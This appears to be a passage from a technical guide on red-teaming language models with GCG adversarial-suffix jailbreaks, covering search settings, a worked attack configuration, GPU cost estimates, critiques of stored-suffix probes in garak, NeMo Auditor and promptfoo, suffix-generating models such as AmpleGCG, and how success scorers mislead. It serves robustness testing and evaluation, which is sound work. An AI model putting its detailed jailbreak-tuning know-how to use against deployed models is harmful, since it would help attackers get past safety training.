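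A tester may use the wrong chat template by accident. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a testing toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, reports that some models on Hugging Face come with templates that differ from the developer's own. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same script gives the model a different input the next day.

### Starting string and length

nanoGCG starts from 20 copies of the letter x, and the usual choice in research is 20 exclamation marks. The standard search swaps tokens but never adds or removes any, so the starting string also fixes the length.

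A search takes much less time when it starts from a suffix that has already worked on an easy request. When Jia and colleagues started each search this way, the average number of steps fell from 510 to 180 and the success rate rose from 54% to 68%. However, the results are no longer independent, since one effective suffix can help with every request that follows. Reusing suffixes therefore suits a tester who only wants to break as many requests as possible, while starting from neutral text is better for measuring how hard each request is to break.

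Suffix length matters most on models with stronger defences. For an older Llama model without special training, Kim and colleagues found a working suffix with 20 tokens and 100 steps. After they trained the model to avoid a particular word, they needed 100 tokens and 500 steps. After they also trained it on adversarial suffixes, they needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, and the model then avoided the word only 8.7% of the time. A tester who stopped at the customary 20 tokens and 500 steps might well have called that model robust.

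With a longer suffix, every evaluation takes more compute and the search covers a smaller share of the possible swaps. With 256 shortlisted tokens at each position, a 300-token suffix has 76,800 possible swaps, and 512 candidates cover less than 1% of them, compared with 10% for a 20-token suffix. Finding and removing the tokens that contribute least helps only a little, since the method described in *Mask-GCG* (2025) shortened suffixes by only 7.5%.

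### Position in the prompt

Most testers put the string after the request because Zou and colleagues did. Eddoubi and colleagues also ran the search with the string before the request, then tried each finished string in both positions. The table gives the share of 100 requests that succeeded, as scored by GPT-4.

| Model | Made and tried as suffix | Made as suffix, tried in both places | Made and tried as prefix | Made as prefix, tried in both places |
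|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 41% | 35% | 36% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 97% | 83% | 99% |

The suffix did better on four of the five models, by 23 percentage points on Mistral, but a suffix-only test would have missed a good part of Qwen's weakness. Since nobody can know beforehand which position will work better, the safest course is to search both on a few requests and continue with the better one.

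Moving a finished string to the other end of the request requires only one extra reply, so there is little reason not to try it. The gains in the table are mostly small, though, and adding a second attempt can't lower the success rate, wherever the string is placed. A fairer comparison would be with two attempts in the same place.

A prefix search is also slower in nanoGCG. By default, the program stores its computation for all the text before the string and reuses it for every candidate. In a prefix search, the request comes after the string, so the program has to process the request again for each candidate.

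### Steps, candidates and shortlist

If a run has too few steps, the search stops while the loss is still falling. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the loss for standard GCG on one request to Llama-2 took about 2,000 steps to level off, which is eight times nanoGCG's default. A tester can check for this by plotting the loss, which nanoGCG records at every step.

Running too many steps can make a suffix less effective if it is meant for another model. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models and tested it on others during the run. Its success on the others rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the original four did not rise. Saving intermediate suffixes is therefore worthwhile.

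The setting for the number of candidates per step has different names in nanoGCG and garak. In nanoGCG it is "search_width", and "batch_size" is the number of candidates the GPU processes at once, so lowering "batch_size" saves memory and leaves the search essentially unchanged. In garak, "batch_size" is the number of candidates per step, so lowering it weakens the attack.

Top-k determines how heavily the search relies on the gradient. A very small k may exclude the best swaps, and a very large one fills the pool with tokens that the gradient ranks low. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) improved the gradient itself by halving the part that passes through the model's attention and feed-forward modules. This raised the share of suffixes that made Llama-2 produce the exact target string from 54% to 72%, with no obvious extra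 computation.

### Random seed and stopping rule

GCG draws its candidates at random, and nanoGCG sets no random seed by default, so two identical commands can give different suffixes. An attack on the same request may fail in one run and succeed in the next. Running each request with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance, but the tester has to state whether a request counts as broken if any seed works or whether the success rate is averaged over seeds. The first method always gives a rate at least as high as the second.

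garak stops a search early on success by default, and nanoGCG does so only if the tester asks. nanoGCG's rule, an exact match with the target string, is a poor sign of success. In the tests of gradients by Li and colleagues, 54% of standard GCG's suffixes passed the exact-match test, but a trained classifier judged only 38% of the attacks successful. At least 16 of the 100 suffixes had therefore produced the intended opening without a harmful answer. The rule can also fail the other way, when a model complies in different words and the search carries on for nothing.

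Reading the replies during the search avoids both problems and adds little computation. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. Processing the prompt and generating a 256-token reply takes about 7 × 10¹², or 2% as many. Generating a reply will add more than 2% to the time a step takes, because a GPU generates text one token at a time but checks candidates in bulk. If a reply is generated only every ten steps, the delay should hardly be noticeable.

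### One request or many

A search for a single suffix across 25 requests evaluates every candidate on each request. With the 2023 settings and all 25 requests included from the start, this takes 500 × 512 × 25 = 6.4 million evaluations, the same number as 25 separate searches. Zou and colleagues added requests gradually, which takes fewer evaluations. Anyone can paste the resulting suffix after a new request, so this kind of search is the better test of whether an attack could spread. Separate searches are better for finding out whether a determined attacker could get the model to comply with a particular request.

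It isn't clear whether one shared suffix or separate suffixes give the higher success rate. On Llama-2, Zou and colleagues had more success with a shared suffix, while Li and colleagues had more with separate ones (38% against 27%).

### The retokenisation filter

Like nanoGCG, garak by default discards any candidate whose tokens change when it is converted to text and back. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) says that standard GCG keeps all the candidates in a step if every one of them fails this check. The final suffix can then be a token sequence that can't be reproduced by typing it as text, so it needs a separate check.

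The filter also means that 512 candidates is a maximum. PandaGuard, another open-source testing framework, computes the loss only for candidates that pass the filter and does not replace the rest (*Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*). The share of the search this removes depends on the tokenizer.

*AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation rather than only the suffix, because the suffix's first characters can merge with the end of the request, and its last characters with the template. Over 3,000 GCG runs, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters, and 94% of the runs contained at least one. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed an ordinary filter were impossible to type. Together with similar corrections, such as to spaces and end-of-turn markers, the stricter check gave success rates up to 28% higher on some models with the same weights,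 requests and algorithm, so those models had previously looked more robust than they were.

An attacker who runs the model's weights can enter tokens directly instead of typing text. So if the weights will be public, a tester can reasonably turn the filter off, as long as they don't report the result as an attack that works through a chat window.

### From evaluations to GPU hours

*Claudini* uses a standard approximation for the arithmetic. For a model with $N$ parameters (not counting embeddings) and an input and output of $T$ tokens in total, a forward pass takes $2NT$ operations and a backward pass $4NT$. One GCG step needs a forward and a backward pass for the gradient, then a forward pass for each of $B$ candidates:

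$$C_{\text{step}} \approx 6NT + 2NTB = 2NT(B+3).$$

With 512 candidates, computing the gradient takes less than 1% of the computation, and checking swaps takes nearly all the rest. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the model, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as much as a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model also needs several GPUs to hold it.

Measured times for Llama-2-7B-Chat on an A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, agree fairly well. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 9.2 seconds per step with 512 candidates, or 18 milliseconds per candidate. Jia and colleagues report 5.4 seconds with 256, or 21 milliseconds. Times can differ even between models of the same size, and Zhao and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B took about half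 as long as Llama-2. The table uses the 18-millisecond figure.

| Configuration | Steps × candidates | Evaluations | Estimated A100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGCG sample script | 500 × 64 | 32,000 | 10 minutes |
| garak defaults, one request | 500 × 128 | 64,000 | 19 minutes |
| nanoGCG defaults | 250 × 512 | 128,000 | 38 minutes |
| 2023 settings | 500 × 512 | 256,000 | 77 minutes |
| garak defaults, 50 requests | 500 × 128 × 50 | 3.2 million | 16 hours |
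| 2023 settings, one suffix for 25 requests | 500 × 512 × 25 | 6.4 million | 32 hours |

The figures in the table are estimates for runs that never stop early. nanoGCG should be somewhat faster than estimated because it reuses its computation for the fixed text.

Kim and colleagues needed far more time, an average of 12 A100-hours per string. They optimised each string over ten requests, often for 500 steps or more. With 512 candidates per step, 500 steps over ten requests would require 2.56 million evaluations, which would take about 13 hours at the rate in the table. So their figure is about what one would expect for a shared suffix, but much too high as an estimate for a single request.

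Newer GPUs shorten these run times. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly three times the A100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic and the B200 at roughly seven times. If the software used the newer GPUs as fully as the A100, the 77-minute run would take about 25 minutes on an H100 and 11 on a B200. Assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, the 16-hour garak scan would cost $32 on an A100. Almost anyone, including attackers, can afford to run a GCG test on a small model.

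However, hours on a particular machine are a poor basis for comparing attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) recommends counting arithmetic operations (FLOPs) instead, because the choice of GPU, low-level code and batching can change the running time by orders of magnitude without changing the attack's difficulty. *Claudini* gives every method in its main comparison the same budget of 10¹⁷ operations, which would be enough for about 300 steps of standard GCG on Llama 3.1 8B.

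### Probe sampling

Probe sampling, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, saves time by screening the candidates with a small "draft" model. In each step:

1. GCG draws its 512 candidates as usual.
2. The draft model, for example GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, computes the loss of all 512.
3. The tested model computes the loss of a random sample of 32, the probe set.
4. The program compares how the two models rank those 32 and calculates an agreement score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
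5. It keeps the candidates that the draft model ranks best, and keeps more of them when agreement is low. The tested model computes the loss of these too.
6. The best candidate from the probe set and the kept set becomes the new suffix.

The number of candidates it keeps in step 5 is

$$\max\left(1,\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{B}{R}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of candidates and $R$ a setting that controls how aggressively to cut. With $B = 512$, $R = 8$ and the average agreement for GPT-2, 0.45, it keeps about 35. The tested model then evaluates 67 candidates instead of 512.

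On Llama-2, this cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, a speed-up of 3.5 times. The paper's better-known figure of 5.6 also includes simulated annealing, a separate technique that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape a dead end. Gray Swan AI measured a speed-up of up to 2.9 times in nanoGCG. The right comparison for that result is 3.5, because nanoGCG has no annealing option.

Probe sampling sped up the search without lowering its success rate. Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 81% with probe sampling and 69% without it, counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. They suggest that the extra randomness helps. Jia and colleagues, who also checked replies by hand, found a much smaller difference, with 56% for probe sampling and 54% without it.

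The draft model's contribution is less clear. Under the formula printed in the paper, two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average, so GPT-2's 0.45 would mean it ranks swaps no better than chance. If the program uses the ordinary rank correlation instead, 0.45 is moderate agreement. Of the seven draft models Zhao and colleagues tried, the one with the highest agreement score had the lowest success rate, and the one with the lowest score had the highest success rate. This may be because low agreement makes the program check more candidates with the tested model.

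Probe sampling can make GCG stronger or weaker, depending on the setting $R$. With $R = 8$, the default in nanoGCG, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85% of a separate set of requests, compared with 66% for ordinary GCG. With $R = 64$, it succeeded on only 60%. Gray Swan AI's example of probe sampling sets $R$ to 64, so a tester who copies it may get a faster but weaker attack than ordinary GCG.

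### A worked configuration

Suppose a developer is about to release a chat model with 14 billion parameters and wants to know whether GCG can break it under its standard system prompt. The tester has the weights and eight A100s. A reasonable first run with nanoGCG would look like this:

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 without duplicates, all refused when sent alone | Every success is then due to the attack |
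| Target string | Best of about five openings, screened by prefilling | Models differ in how they begin a reply |
| Template and system prompt | As shipped, with any date fixed | The suffix has to work on the real input |
| Starting string | 20 neutral tokens | Keeps requests independent and results comparable with published ones |
| Position | After the request, with a few trial searches in front | Neither position is better on every model |
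| Steps, candidates, top-k | 500, 512, 256 | Matches the 2023 search |
| Retokenisation filter | On, plus a check of the whole finished prompt | Users of the product can only send text |
| Probe sampling | On, with R = 8 and a probe set of 32 | Saves more than half the time |
| Stopping rule | None; score a reply to every tenth saved string | An exact match with the target is a poor sign of success |
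| Random seeds | Three per request, chosen beforehand | Shows how much depends on luck |

Most of these settings are nanoGCG's defaults, but the tester has to raise the number of steps, set the seeds and turn on probe sampling. nanoGCG returns the string from every step, so a short script can collect and score the model's replies to those strings afterwards.

At the rate measured for Llama-2-7B, one 500-step search on a model twice as large would take about two and a half A100-hours. The 150 searches would take about 380 A100-hours without probe sampling, or about 130 if probe sampling makes them 2.9 times faster. With probe sampling, eight A100s would finish in a little under 17 hours. The tester should repeat a handful of searches without probe sampling to check that it doesn't cause the search to miss successful attacks on this model.

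The first run will probably fail on some requests. For those, the tester can start again from a suffix that worked on another request, and then try a 100-token suffix and 2,000 steps, as the experience of Kim and colleagues suggests. Each of these longer searches takes at least four times as much compute, so it makes sense to run them only on the remaining requests. The report should give their results separately, because they come from a stronger attack than the first run.

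Another team can repeat the test only if the tester records more than the settings in the table. They also need:

- the exact version of the weights and their numerical precision, including any quantisation;
- the versions of nanoGCG, Transformers and the tokenizer, and the type of GPU;
- every request with its target string, and the seed for each run;
- the full sequence of token numbers that the model received, including the system prompt and template;
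- the loss and string at each step, for failed runs as well as successful ones;
- the replies, the settings used to generate them, and the scorer's verdicts;
- the computation spent on the search, separately from that spent on generating replies.

*AdversariaLLM* stores the token IDs at every step because they reveal a changed date or a stray space that the text of the settings would not show.

Even with all of this, the second team may not get identical results. Different hardware or a different batch size can produce slightly different numbers from the same seed. When the Munich researchers had Llama 3.1 8B generate replies in batches with the standard code, only 19% of the 256-token replies matched those it gave when handling one prompt at a time. Their own code raised this to 71%. For the suffixes that matter most, the tester should generate the final replies one at a time and save them.

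## What do tools test when they reuse stored suffixes?

Many scans that report a GCG result only send stored suffixes, usually made on a different model, and check whether the tested model refuses. They do this mainly because the tester has no access to gradients. Even when a company hosts an open model and charges per request, it returns only text, although anyone could download the weights and compute the gradients themselves.

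Running the attack live also takes a lot of time and hardware. At the rates given earlier, garak's live probe would take about 16 hours on an A100 to attack a seven-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for a team that wants to scan its product after every change. The problem is worse for larger models. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and needs a server full of GPUs just to load.

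Testing a stored suffix takes only one prompt and one reply, but the suffix works only if it transfers to the tested model. Stored suffixes are therefore much easier for a model to withstand than a live search.

### garak's 26 prompts

The default GCG probe in garak is suffix.GCGCached, which some reports list as gcg.GCGCached. It reads 13 suffixes from a text file and adds each to two requests, one for bomb-making instructions and one for a plan to steal from a charity, which makes 26 prompts. garak sends these to the model, and a detector called MitigationBypass checks the replies for signs of refusal. A reply that contains one counts as a pass.

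A perfect score is hard to interpret because most chat models refuse both requests when asked plainly, and the probe never sends either request without a suffix. A model would pass all 26 prompts if it were robust to adversarial suffixes in general, but it would also pass if these 13 strings had no effect on it, and 13 strings of random characters would probably give the same result.

The strings probably have little effect, because garak stores them as ordinary text. A model with a different vocabulary from the original splits that text into different tokens, so it never receives the sequence that the search found.

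#### Where the suffixes came from

garak's developers cite the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues as the source of the method, but they don't name the model on which they made the suffixes. The strings themselves contain some clues. They mix fragments of German, French and Spanish words with scraps of LaTeX and programming code, which fits the 32,000-token vocabulary that Llama-2 and Vicuna share. All 13 also end with an opening square bracket. In Llama-2's chat template, the marker that closes the user's turn begins with the same character, so the program may have mistaken a piece of the template for the end of the suffix. Llama-2 therefore seems the likeliest source, although early Mistral models use the same marker.

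At least one of the suffixes looks barely optimised. It has 20 tokens, the customary length, and 11 of them are exclamation marks, the customary starting text. The search had therefore probably changed only nine positions when it stopped. If every step were equally likely to change any position, the number of steps $n$ that would leave 11 of 20 untouched is given by

$$20 \times \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{n} = 11, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx 12.$$

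This figure is rough because real searches don't choose positions evenly. But Jia and colleagues needed an average of 510 steps to attack Llama-2, so unless the search was very lucky, this suffix was probably never a strong attack, even on the model it was made for.

A tester can check whether the probe still works by running it on a model it should break. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B are the obvious candidates, and sending 26 prompts to each would take a few minutes on one GPU. If the suffixes fail on those models, a pass on a newer model is almost no evidence that the newer model resists this kind of attack.

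The probe's label can also be misleading. garak lists the probe's goal as making the model disregard the system prompt, but none of the 26 prompts contains or mentions one. If garak is connected to a finished product, the product may add its own system prompt, but the detector will still check only whether the reply looks like a refusal. A pass therefore shouldn't be reported as evidence that the system prompt is secure.

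#### A newer probe with the same limitation

Newer documentation for garak includes a probe called AdaptiveAttacks, which is also on by default. The probe is named after a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who jailbroke leading models without using gradients. They used a prompt template that forces the model to start its reply agreeably, added a suffix found by random search, and reused suffixes from one model on another.

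garak's version keeps a paraphrase of the template and a small set of finished suffixes, and does no search. It is therefore not an adaptive attack in the usual sense, since nothing in it changes to suit the tested model. It may well succeed more often than GCGCached because the template is in plain English and most models will read it in much the same way. But if a prompt does succeed, the tester can't tell whether the template or the suffix was responsible without trying each on its own.

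### The default scan in NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor

A probe that one tool runs by default can spread to other tools. NVIDIA offers garak's probes through NeMo Auditor, a service for scanning language models. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, with examples from September 2025, shows that the default scan includes GCGCached but not the live GCG search.

The default scan collects three replies to each prompt, so the GCG part comes to 26 × 3 = 78 requests out of roughly 29,000, or about one in 370. A live search with the 2023 settings would need 256,000 evaluations for a single harmful request, almost nine times as many as the number of requests in the whole default scan. (Evaluating a candidate takes less work than writing a reply, so the difference in computation is smaller than that.)

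garak sorts its probes into tiers by importance and puts both GCG tests, the live search and the 26 stored prompts, in the second tier. Someone choosing probes from a list could easily miss how different the two tests are.

### AVID's scans of 2026

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of failures in AI systems, has published the results of many garak scans. AVID (2026) reports that LFM2-24B-A2B, an open model from Liquid AI, passed all 26 GCGCached prompts in March 2026. In AVID reports of the same date, the model passed only 2 of 9 prompts from the stored TAP probe and 1 of 3 from the stored AutoDAN probe.

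The TAP and AutoDAN probes also reuse earlier attacks, but these attacks are in readable language. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses one language model to write and refine jailbreak prompts for use against another. AutoDAN starts with jailbreaks written by people and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. Some of AVID's other scans use prompts from the DAN ("Do Anything Now") family, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. One probe sends variants of a single prompt, DAN 11.0, another sends jailbreaks collected from the internet, and a third, DRA, disguises the harmful words and has the model reconstruct them.

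Three other models show much the same contrast. The table gives the number of prompts that each model passed on the refusal check.

| Model | Developer | Stored GCG suffixes | Other jailbreak probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B-A2B | Liquid AI | 26 of 26 | TAP 2 of 9; AutoDAN 1 of 3; DAN 11.0 variants 10 of 127; collected jailbreaks 79 of 256 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Moonshot AI | 26 of 26 | TAP 3 of 9; AutoDAN 3 of 3 |
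| Gemma 3n E4B | Google | 26 of 26 | DAN 11.0 variants 27 of 127; DRA 5 of 60 |
| rnj-1-instruct | Essential AI | 26 of 26 | DAN 11.0 variants 45 of 127; collected jailbreaks 95 of 256 |

The reports are easy to misread. Each one has a statement that the scan counted failures, but the table underneath gives the number of passes. AVID's *Database* also defines a report as an occurrence of a failure, which doesn't fit a scan with no failures. AVID files these scans as "measurements", its term for any quantitative evaluation with data and a metric, so a model's appearance in the list doesn't mean that the attack worked.

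#### What the contrast supports

A perfect score on GCGCached doesn't mean that a model resists jailbreaks in general. LFM2 passed every GCG prompt, but with the same hosting company and detector, it passed only 92 of 395 prompts (23%) from the other four probes. Two of those probes, TAP and AutoDAN, had only nine and three prompts, too few to show much by themselves, but LFM2 also failed most of the 383 prompts in the two larger probes.

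GCGCached also fails to distinguish between these models. On the DAN 11.0 variants, AVID reports that rnj-1 passed 35% of prompts and LFM2 passed 8%. On the stored GCG suffixes, all four models got full marks, so a developer learns very little about a new model from seeing it get full marks too.

Kimi K2 is a partial exception to the pattern, since it passed all three AutoDAN prompts in AVID's results. Stored prompts in readable language can also fail on a new model, though three prompts are too few to support a strong conclusion.

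#### What it can't support

These scans don't show that the four models resist GCG. The scans went through Together AI, a hosting company, and GCGCached doesn't compute any gradients. A live search might still break the models easily. Li and colleagues broke Qwen3.5-4B on most requests with a live search, and that model could plausibly pass all 26 stored prompts too.

Researchers could settle the question for at least two of the four models, Gemma 3n and rnj-1. Google designed Gemma 3n to run on phones and laptops, and rnj-1 has about eight billion parameters, so either would fit on a single data-centre GPU. Both have public weights, so researchers wouldn't need the developer's permission.

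The scans compare old GCG suffixes, fitted token by token to an unnamed model, with readable prompts that any model trained on English can parse. Readable prompts have an obvious advantage when reused on a new model, so the scans don't show that readable jailbreaks are a stronger method than GCG. GCG could outperform them if the tool ran a new search on the tested model.

The probes also contain different requests. Half of GCGCached is about bomb-making, which is probably among the requests that developers train models hardest to refuse. Many DAN prompts mainly ask the model to adopt a persona, and a model that does so without producing anything harmful may fail the refusal check. The low scores on those probes therefore probably exaggerate how much harmful material the models produced. For a fairer comparison, a tester could use the same two requests in every attack and have a person read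 the replies.

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of detector. LFM2 passed one of the three AutoDAN prompts on the refusal check but all three on dan.DAN, garak's other detector for that probe. With the DAN 11.0 variants, AVID found the opposite pattern in Gemma, which passed 27 of 127 on the refusal check and none on dan.DAN.

AVID's totals match the number of prompts, so each prompt got only one reply. Such a scan would usually miss a suffix that works a quarter of the time.

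### promptfoo's remote GCG strategy

promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, has a GCG option that is harder to classify. Its users write a configuration file that lists the attacks they want, which promptfoo calls strategies. Promptfoo's *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* documents a single setting for this one: n, the number of suffixes for each prompt. The default is 1.

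On the same page, Promptfoo advises against using GCG in routine tests because it takes a lot of computation and rarely works. Promptfoo estimates that only about 2% of the suffixes succeed on models like GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the default setting, a tester would therefore have about a 2% chance of getting such a model to comply with a given request. If the suffixes succeeded or failed independently, setting n to 20, as in Promptfoo's example, would raise the chance to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The true figure is probably lower, because a request that fails with one suffix is likely to fail with others.

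Further down, Promptfoo quotes success rates of 88% and 99% from the original paper. Those are white-box results for Vicuna-7B, and they don't apply to a commercial model that wasn't used in the search. The 2% figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is more relevant to most users, but that model dates from 2023, and Promptfoo doesn't explain how it got the number.

#### Are the suffixes optimised, generated or retrieved?

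Promptfoo describes a gradient search that optimises suffixes to transfer across several models and prompts. If the description is accurate, someone runs the search on surrogate models. It can't run on the tested model, because the strategy has no setting for the location of the model's weights. The strategy also has no settings for the target string or the number of steps.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists GCG among the strategies that use remote inference in the free Community edition, so the user's computer sends the prompt to an outside server and gets the attack back. Promptfoo doesn't name the surrogate models or say whether the server runs a new search for every prompt. It does warn that the computation grows in proportion to n, which would be odd if the server only looked up finished strings. The warning would fit either a new search or a model trained to write suffixes.

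In the same table, Promptfoo groups GCG with its "dynamic" strategies, which it describes as using an attacker model to refine a prompt over repeated calls to the tested model. That doesn't match Promptfoo's own description of GCG, in which the attack uses no feedback from the tested model. The label therefore doesn't mean that the attack adapts to a user's product.

For a tester, Promptfoo's strategy is a black-box transfer test however the server produces the suffixes. A failed attack shows that a few suffixes made elsewhere didn't work. A team with an unreleased product should also consider whether it can let its test prompts leave the company.

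Promptfoo itself rates the GCG strategy's cost as high and its likely increase in attack success rate as only 0–10%. It gives 20–30% for encoding a request in Base64, which costs almost nothing, and 70–90% for its own Meta Agent, which learns from earlier attempts against the same system. These are a vendor's estimates, and the highest is for a product it promotes, so they are only a rough guide. Promptfoo also leaves GCG out of the two strategies it recommends as enough for most users.

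### AmpleGCG, a model that writes suffixes

A language model can also learn to write adversarial suffixes. Liao and Sun trained one in *AmpleGCG* (2024) after noticing that GCG discards many suffixes that work, sometimes even when the one with the lowest loss doesn't.

They built the generator in roughly this way:

1. Run GCG on many harmful requests and save the suffixes from the intermediate steps.
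2. Try them on the model and keep the ones that make it comply.
3. Train a language model on the pairs of request and successful suffix.
4. Give the trained model a new request and have it write a large number of suffixes.

The step that takes the most compute happens only once. Afterwards, AmpleGCG could write 200 suffixes for a request in four seconds, while a full GCG search takes more than an hour to produce one. The attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, and on 99% of requests to the early 2024 version of GPT-3.5. A request counted as a success if any of its many suffixes worked, so these rates aren't comparable with the success rate for a single suffix.

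Later in 2024, Kumar, Liao and colleagues released an improved version, *AmpleGCG-Plus*, which needed fewer attempts. It raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat by up to 17% and more than tripled the rate on GPT-4. It worked about as well on the newer GPT-4o models as on GPT-4. It also exposed weaknesses in circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal computation when the model starts to produce something harmful.

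All of these models are now old, and the results don't show how either generator would do against a model released in late 2026. Generating suffixes still has a clear advantage over using a fixed list because each suffix is written for the request being tested. With 200 suffixes for each of 50 requests, a tester would send 10,000 prompts, about a third as many as in NeMo Auditor's default scan, and wouldn't need access to the tested model's weights.

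A generator still can't adjust to the tested model. It was trained on suffixes that worked on particular older models, and it produces similar ones. If all 200 suffixes fail, the tested model may be robust, or it may differ from those older models. The same ambiguity arises when GCGCached's 13 fixed suffixes fail, although 200 varied attempts at a request are a better test.

### When a stored suffix is worth sending

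Stored suffixes are most useful when they come from the tester's own system. If a live search breaks a model before release and the developer retrains it, the old suffixes can go into a regression test, which checks that a fixed problem hasn't come back. promptfoo's "retry" strategy does this for attacks of all kinds, and Promptfoo expects it to raise the attack success rate by 50–70%. It makes sense that attacks that have already worked on a system would do much better than suffixes made elsewhere.

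garak users could do something similar with little effort. Because GCGCached reads its suffixes from a text file, a tester should be able to replace the 13 old ones with the results of a recent live search and keep the rest of the scan unchanged. The two requests are written into the code, so the search should use the same two. A developer that trains several versions of a model in a row could run one live search on an early version and then test every later one in minutes. Passing would still show only that the old suffixes had stopped working, so the final version should get a new search.

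A stored suffix can also test a filter. Some products check incoming text for gibberish before it reaches the model, and a typical GCG suffix is a reasonable test of that check, even if it wouldn't have worked on the model. The tester needs to look at the filter's log, though, because if the model refuses, the final reply looks much the same whether the filter missed the suffix or there was no filter.

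The buyer of a commercial attack library may not see how the vendor made the suffixes, so it's worth asking which model they came from, when the vendor made them, and how often they still work on that model. The vendor should also be able to supply results for the same requests without suffixes. If it can't, the buyer can run that comparison on their own product with a few dozen extra prompts.

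## How does a tool decide that an attack succeeded?

Red-teaming tools use four main kinds of scorer. Of the two simplest, one checks whether the reply opens with the target string, and the other checks whether it contains a phrase typical of refusals. A third kind asks a language model whether the reply refuses, and a fourth uses a classifier trained to recognise harmful content. The table shows how each would probably score five kinds of reply to a GCG attack.

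| Reply | Target string | Refusal phrases | Model asked about refusal | Harm classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees as intended, then turns to nonsense | Success | Success | Depends on whether it sees the request | Usually failure |
| Refuses in unusual words | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Complies, but opens differently | Failure | Success | Success | Success |
| Complies, but includes a stock apology | Depends on the opening | Failure | Success | Success |
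| Gives confident, made-up instructions | Depends on the opening | Success | Success | Often success |

### Matching the target string

An exact match is a useful check on whether the search achieved what it was optimising for. It is also the right test when the target string is itself the harmful content, as with the harmful strings in AdvBench. For ordinary requests, it checks only the opening of the answer, so a suffix can pass without producing a harmful answer. This happened with some of the suffixes that Li and colleagues made for Llama-2.

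### Looking for refusal phrases

The default scorer for garak's GCG probes is MitigationBypass, which searches the reply for phrases that ChatGPT used to refuse requests. Garak's developers took these phrases from a collection of shared conversations that was also used to train Vicuna. If the scorer finds none of them, it records a hit, meaning a successful jailbreak, even if the reply is garbled or off-topic.

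A scorer that checks responses against a list of refusal phrases counts a refusal as a successful attack if its wording isn't on the list. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) used a similar scorer on several versions of a model and found that, in one setting, it missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals. It missed the most on the versions with the lowest reported refusal rates, so part of the apparent difference between versions came from the scorer.

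Long lists of refusal phrases cause the opposite error. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, uses a list that includes "illegal" and "is not", and the scorer looks for these phrases anywhere in the reply. A reply that gave full instructions and mentioned that they were illegal would count as a refusal.

Phrase lists are least accurate when an attack leads the model to do a different task instead of answering the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured with a phrase list, but 2.7% when measured with a language model that checked for specific and convincing answers. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English.

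garak also has a newer detector, ModernBERTRefusal, a small language model trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. It should recognise more unusual refusals, but it still checks only whether the model refused.

### Asking a language model whether the reply refuses

PyRIT's SelfAskRefusalScorer asks a language model only whether the reply is a refusal. A second component inverts the answer, so "not a refusal" counts as a success. If a content filter blocked the whole reply, PyRIT records a refusal without calling the model. A partly blocked reply still goes to the model, according to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*.

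Microsoft checks for refusal separately from harm because its harm scorers tended to give high scores to refusals that mentioned the dangerous subject. But the refusal check can count a reply as a successful attack when it neither refuses nor helps. In one example from Microsoft's guide *Refusal Scorer*, a user asks about renewable energy and gets a recipe for guacamole. The recipe is classified as a refusal if the scorer is given the user's request. Without the request, it isn't, and a tool that inverts the refusal score to measure success would count it as a success. In an older version of the guide, the scorer also classified a reply that asked for more details about a dangerous request as not a refusal.

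Microsoft has compared its scorers with human labels, which few other toolmakers do. In Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, the inverted refusal scorer, which counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, matches the human label on 83% of replies when it runs on GPT-4o. Its precision, the share of recorded successes that are real, is 0.76, and its recall, the share of real successes that it records, is 0.96. Another scorer, which checks whether the reply achieved the attacker's objective, has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.70. A team that plans to read every recorded success by hand would do better with the refusal scorer, because it misses fewer real successes.

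A precision of 0.76 doesn't carry over to a robust model. Working back from Microsoft's figures, about 48% of the replies in its test set were real successes, and the scorer wrongly flagged about 28% of the others. Suppose that it made errors at the same rates on a model that complied with only 5% of requests. It would record a success rate of

$$0.96 \times 5\% + 0.28 \times 95\% \approx 32\%,$$

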